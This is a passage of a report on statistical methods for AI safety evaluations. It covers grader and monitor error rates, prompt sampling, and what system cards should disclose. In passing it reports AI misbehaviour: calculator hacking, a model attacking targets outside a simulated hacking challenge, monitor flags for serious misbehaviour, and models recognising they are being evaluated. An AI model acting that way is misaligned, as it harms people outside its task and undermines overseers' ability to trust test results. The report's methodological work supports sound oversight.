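A threshold of 2.9 per 100,000 is lower than GPT-5.4's measured rates in 19 of the 20 categories OpenAI already tracked, but a threshold of 14 is higher than the rates in 8 of them, including self-harm, extremism and graphic violence. Before release, when the developer has only the replays, the threshold is 50 per 100,000 if one instance in five is recognised. Calculator hacking occurred 35 times per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's real traffic, so a new behaviour equally common in the replays could go unnoticed.

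The requirement to recognise 10 instances makes a large difference. If one recognised instance were enough for OpenAI to investigate, an audit that recognised one in five would have a threshold of 3.8, not much higher than the original. All these figures assume that the audit is equally likely to recognise every instance. If it doesn't count a certain behaviour as a problem, it will miss every instance of that behaviour, and no threshold applies.

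There is very little evidence about which of these cases is closest to the truth. The retrospective audit for calculator hacking is one success in one trial. An audit that catches only 1 in 20 new kinds of failure would have a 5% chance of the same result. For a stronger test, OpenAI could hide each known category from the auditor in turn and count how many it rediscovers.

### Why the two errors can't be fully separated

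Even with human labels, an evaluator can't always tell how much of an error comes from the prompts and how much from the grader, because the grader's error rates depend on which prompts it grades.

The pharmacy's grader catches 62% of failures on the evaluation prompts. Suppose it catches 80% of failures about children and 30% of failures about adults. The evaluation has 64 failures about children and 36 about adults, which gives the 62%. In real use, questions about children are less common, so 60% of failures concern adults. The grader's sensitivity then falls to 50%, even though it marks each answer the same way.

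If the pharmacy ignores this, its correction will be wrong. With a false positive rate of 2%, the grader flags 5.8% of answers in real use. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity of 62% gives a failure rate of 6.4%, but the true rate is 8%. The pharmacy needs to estimate error rates from human-labelled responses sampled the same way as the responses it wants to measure, as Pinterest does.

The split between the two errors also depends on the order of the calculation. If the pharmacy starts from the evaluation prompts, grader bias is −2 points and the change in prompts adds 2 points. If it starts from real use, grader bias is about −2.2 points and the change in prompts adds about 2.2. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 0.2 points because the grader is less accurate on one mix of questions than on the other, so neither the prompts nor the grader alone accounts for that difference.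 It would be larger if the grader's accuracy varied more between the two mixes.

### Better accuracy through easier prompts

An evaluator can make a grader look more accurate by removing the prompts it handles badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a version of this called ReliableBench. It ranks 100 harmful requests by how accurately the four graders marked the responses, then keeps the 41 with the highest accuracy. This raised average accuracy from 53–57% to 70%.

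The gain came from leaving out 59 of the 100 requests, not from better graders, and models may behave differently on the requests that remain. If a model fails on 5% of responses to the 41 easy requests and 15% of responses to the other 59, its overall failure rate is 10.9%. Even a perfect grader would give an estimate of 5% if it used only the easy requests. The researchers warn that safety evaluations may already favour harms that are easy for graders to classify over subtler or more dangerous ones.

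The 70% may also overstate the improvement. The researchers seem to have chosen the requests and measured the improvement using the same labels, so some requests may have been chosen because the graders happened to do well on them. They checked that the improvement appeared across different models and attacks, but did not test it on new requests.

ReliableBench is still useful for comparing attacks or models on those 41 kinds of request, where grader errors should distort the comparison less, but it can't estimate a failure rate for the full set. The researchers also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at most one of the four graders graded correctly. It can help find a new grader's weaknesses, but error rates measured on it would be far higher than on ordinary responses.

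An evaluator who wants accuracy and coverage can keep all 100 requests, use the automated graders for the 41 easy ones, and have people label a random sample of responses to the other 59. This costs more than dropping the hard requests, but the result covers all 100.

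## What should an evaluation report disclose about prompts and graders?

An evaluation report should describe the prompts and the grader in enough detail for readers to work out which population the failure rate applies to and how far off the rate could be. Developers' system cards already contain some of this information, but readers often have to do the arithmetic themselves, and the grader's error rates may not appear next to the results.

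### What developers publish now

The GPT-6 Astra card discloses that OpenAI chose difficult prompts. Its main set of harmful requests again consists of Challenging Prompts. To test for factual errors, OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake. Its jailbreak prompts come from attacker models told to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI warns that none of the error rates on these prompts represent ordinary use.

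The text accompanying the harmful requests doesn't give the number of conversations in the set or the grader's error rate. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate how much chance or grader error might have affected the scores. OpenAI does publish 95% intervals for the jailbreak prompts, but ordinary intervals of this kind account only for chance.

OpenAI gives more numbers for dots, its always-on agents that run on Astra. In one test, each of 100 runs received 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks, and OpenAI recorded no successful attack. That makes 16,600 attacks, but an agent that spots the first malicious email may be on its guard for the rest, so the cautious count is 100 runs. These are the 95% upper limits on the failure rate for this test and two others with no failures, assuming the grader missed nothing:

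| Test | Sample with no failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails, counting emails | 16,600 | 0.02% |
| Malicious emails, counting runs | 100 | 3% |
| Misleading notifications | 151 | 2% |
| Permissions changed during a task | 17 | 16% |

OpenAI reports the result for misleading notifications as 0.00%. The two decimal places suggest far more precision than 151 tasks can provide.

For its simulation of coding work, OpenAI gives the exact number of tasks (54,218) and the number of flags for serious misbehaviour (34 for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. But OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's error rates alongside the counts, and readers need them to estimate how often each model actually misbehaved. If the monitor had raised 30 false alarms for each model and missed nothing, the real counts would be 4 and 43, and Astra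 would have misbehaved about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol instead of about half as often. OpenAI does say that the monitor's highest severity level has only appeared in false alarms or in synthetic tests of the monitor.

OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of this simulation's tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing the result with and without those tasks lets readers see that the comparison doesn't depend on them.

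People often check a grader's work by reviewing only the responses it flagged, which can lower the reported failure rate but can never raise it. In two of the tests of Astra with different time limits, the grader flagged a single response at one setting, and OpenAI's reviewers decided that the flag was a false alarm.

Anthropic followed up flags in a similar way for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its tests of dangerous capabilities and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate underperformance and anything else concerning. A researcher then followed up the transcripts that scored above a set level. The random draw makes the sample representative of those tests, but the researcher's follow-up also leaves out any problems the grader missed.

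OpenAI describes a fuller check of Auto-review, a model that blocks unsafe commands from its agents. The company edited records of its employees' dots so that an action became forbidden, making 30 examples for each of six kinds of violation, and measured how many Auto-review rejected. It also measured how many of 5,000 unedited requests Auto-review denied. These figures approximate Auto-review's sensitivity and false positive rate, although some of the unedited requests may have deserved denial, and the artificial violations may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. With only 30 examples of each kind, even if Auto-review caught all 30, its sensitivity to that kind could be as low as about 90%.

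Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI summarises a monitor's accuracy in one number, g-mean², which is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. A reader can't use this number to correct a failure rate because very different graders can share it. The pharmacy's grader, with a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 98%, scores 0.61, and so would a grader with those two figures swapped. But if 10% of responses were failures, the pharmacy's grader would flag 8% of all responses and the other would flag 44%.

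Changes to tests make it hard to compare one card with another. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its cards because its policies, graders and datasets change. For example, OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find software vulnerabilities, couldn't reliably identify the cause of a flaw, so it added an agent to investigate. Anthropic also updates its tests, as it did for the multi-turn conversations in its Claude Sonnet 5 card.

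According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview card, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. Its failure rate was therefore nearly three times as high (2.2% compared with 0.8%). Between the two cards, Anthropic added a category for controlled substances, split one category and merged two others. The comparison is fair only if both scores use the new categories.

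A low failure rate is also less impressive if the model refuses nearly everything. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 card therefore reports results for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which lets readers check whether the model refuses too much.

### Seven things to disclose

Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. The few facts needed to interpret a failure rate fit in a short table, but even a long card can leave them out.

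Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a corrected rate with an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the test responses and the human-labelled ones. Fiedler asks for Youden's J with an interval and, when two models are compared, the difference in J between them, also with an interval. NIST's AI 800-3, which is advisory, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, so evaluators should say which of these a result describes.

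OpenAI's post on deployment simulation is a good example of what to disclose about prompts. OpenAI gives the source, dates and number of the conversations it used, and explains what it excluded. It also states that the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Suppose the pharmacy is testing a new assistant. It will release the assistant only if fewer than 10% of its answers to questions about doses break the policy. A complete disclosure could look like this:

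| Item | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Answers to dose questions (a quarter of all questions), with the website's usual instructions and filters |
| Sampling and exclusions | Random draw from September's dose questions, without customers who refused consent |
| Independent prompts | 2,000 different questions, one answer each |
| Grader | Model version, settings and full rubric |
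| Calibration set | All 160 flagged answers and a random 368 of the 1,840 passed answers, labelled by two pharmacists |
| Grader's error rates | Sensitivity 50%, false positive rate 1.7% |
| Failure rate, with 95% interval | Raw 8% (6.8% to 9.2%), corrected 13% (10.4% to 15.6%) |

The pharmacists confirmed 130 of the 160 flags. They also read one in five of the passed answers and found 26 failures among those 368, which implies about 130 failures among all the passed answers. That makes an estimated 260 failures in 2,000 answers, or 13%. The whole interval is above 10%, so the pharmacy shouldn't release the assistant.

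The first row includes instructions and filters because they can change a comparison between models. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With OpenAI's default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was therefore 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it.

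### What changes when an item is missing

If the pharmacy published only the raw rate, the assistant would seem to pass, because the whole interval of 6.8% to 9.2% is below the limit. Readers could not tell from the interval that the grader misses half the failures.

Reporting the grader's accuracy instead of its false positive and false negative rates would barely help. The grader judges 92% of answers correctly, but if it flags 8% of answers, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0% (every flag is a false alarm) to 16% (every flag is correct and the grader missed an equal number of failures).

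Leaving out how the pharmacy drew the calibration set could mislead readers even more. The set includes every answer the grader flagged but only a fifth of those it passed. Its 528 labelled answers include 156 failures, of which the grader flagged 130, and 372 acceptable answers, of which it flagged 30. A reader who didn't know this and took the set for a random sample would calculate a sensitivity of 83% and a false positive rate of 8.1%. Correcting the raw 8% with those figures gives a failure rate of almost zero.

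The number of independent prompts affects how confident the pharmacy can be in the result. Suppose its 2,000 prompts were really 100 questions in 20 wordings each, and answers to different wordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.5. The test would then be only as precise as one with about 190 independent questions. The interval around 13% would run from roughly 8% to 18%, so the pharmacy could no longer tell whether the assistant was above or below the limit.

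The sampling method could reverse the decision. If the pharmacy had deliberately made half the questions about children, a measured failure rate of 13% could come from rates of 20% on those questions and 6% on questions about adults. If only a fifth of real dose questions concern children, the failure rate in use would be 8.8%, and the assistant would meet the limit.

The pharmacy's 13% failure rate covers only questions about doses, which make up a quarter of the questions it receives. Its other answers can't break this policy, so its failure rate across all questions is about 3.3%. If a rival chain reports a 5% failure rate across all questions, the comparable figure for the pharmacy is the 3.3%. A reader who didn't know the target population might use the 13% instead and conclude that the rival's assistant was better.

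Finally, the report should give the grader's version, because a change of grader can make a worse assistant look better. Suppose the old assistant's published raw rate was 11% and the new assistant's is 8%. If the pharmacy changed graders in between, and the new grader flags only 5% of the old assistant's saved answers, the new assistant is probably worse. The pharmacy would still need to check that the new grader is equally accurate on both assistants.

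### Privacy, leaked prompts and cost

Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, and OpenAI reports only aggregate findings from them. But developers can still publish the kind of information in the pharmacy's table, because every entry is an aggregate or a description of the method. Without the conversations, outsiders can't check the prompts. They can partly make up for this by using public logs such as WildChat, with the loss of accuracy described earlier.

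Publishing test prompts can also ruin the test. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card describes leaked answers to BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran 11 problems, the model still answered 8 correctly, so up to 3 of the original answers may have depended on the leaks.

OpenAI suspects a similar problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different known flaw. It succeeded 31.5% of the time on a private version containing only flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff. Leaks may not explain the whole gap, because the newer flaws may be harder and the two scores may not count success in the same way.

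Both examples are tests of ability, but safety tests have the same weakness. A model trained on a set of harmful requests may learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer on others.

Keeping prompts secret also makes results harder to interpret, because small differences in wording can have large effects. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These rates differ by a factor of 30, so a reader who saw only one of them would need the instructions to interpret it.

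A developer can compromise by publishing a few example prompts, the total number of prompts and the rules for choosing the rest, while keeping most prompts private. It can also write new prompts for each release and run the old model on them for comparison. For Astra, OpenAI built several tests after training finished, and half of its jailbreak prompts came from an attacker model that it hadn't used to produce training data. These steps make it less likely that a good score reflects familiarity with the test, but readers still have to trust the developer's account of the prompts they can't see.

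Publishing some details of prompts and rubrics could help people cause harm. OpenAI doesn't publish the scenarios it uses to plan safeguards against biological weapons, but it has shown them to selected outside experts. Developers could share sensitive prompts and rubrics in the same way, so that outside experts could confirm that the public description is accurate. The public would then have to trust the experts as well as the developer.

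The items that need human labels take the most work. If each answer took two minutes to read, the pharmacy's two pharmacists would spend about 35 hours in total to each read all 528 answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten failures and ten acceptable responses, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label. This makes better use of labeling time, but finding even ten failures can take a lot of reading when they are rare.

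If an evaluator labels too few outputs, the measured error rates mean little. OpenAI leaves out some of its monitoring results when they are based on fewer than three cases of the behaviour. This rule is sensible, but a monitor that caught all three of three cases could still have a sensitivity as low as 37%. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of labelled failures as well as the percentage caught.

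Evaluators should report the first four items in the table whatever their budget, since they have to settle them to run the test at all. If the pharmacy couldn't afford any labels, it could still publish those items and the raw 8%, and say that it didn't know the grader's error rates.

Developers may also worry that candour will make them look worse than their competitors. If a pharmacy publishes a corrected failure rate of 13% and a rival publishes a raw rate of 8%, the pharmacy's assistant seems less safe even if both assistants fail equally often. If the pharmacy publishes its raw rate too, readers can compare the two raw rates. However, the two graders may differ in accuracy, so a fair comparison requires the rival to publish its grader's error rates as well.
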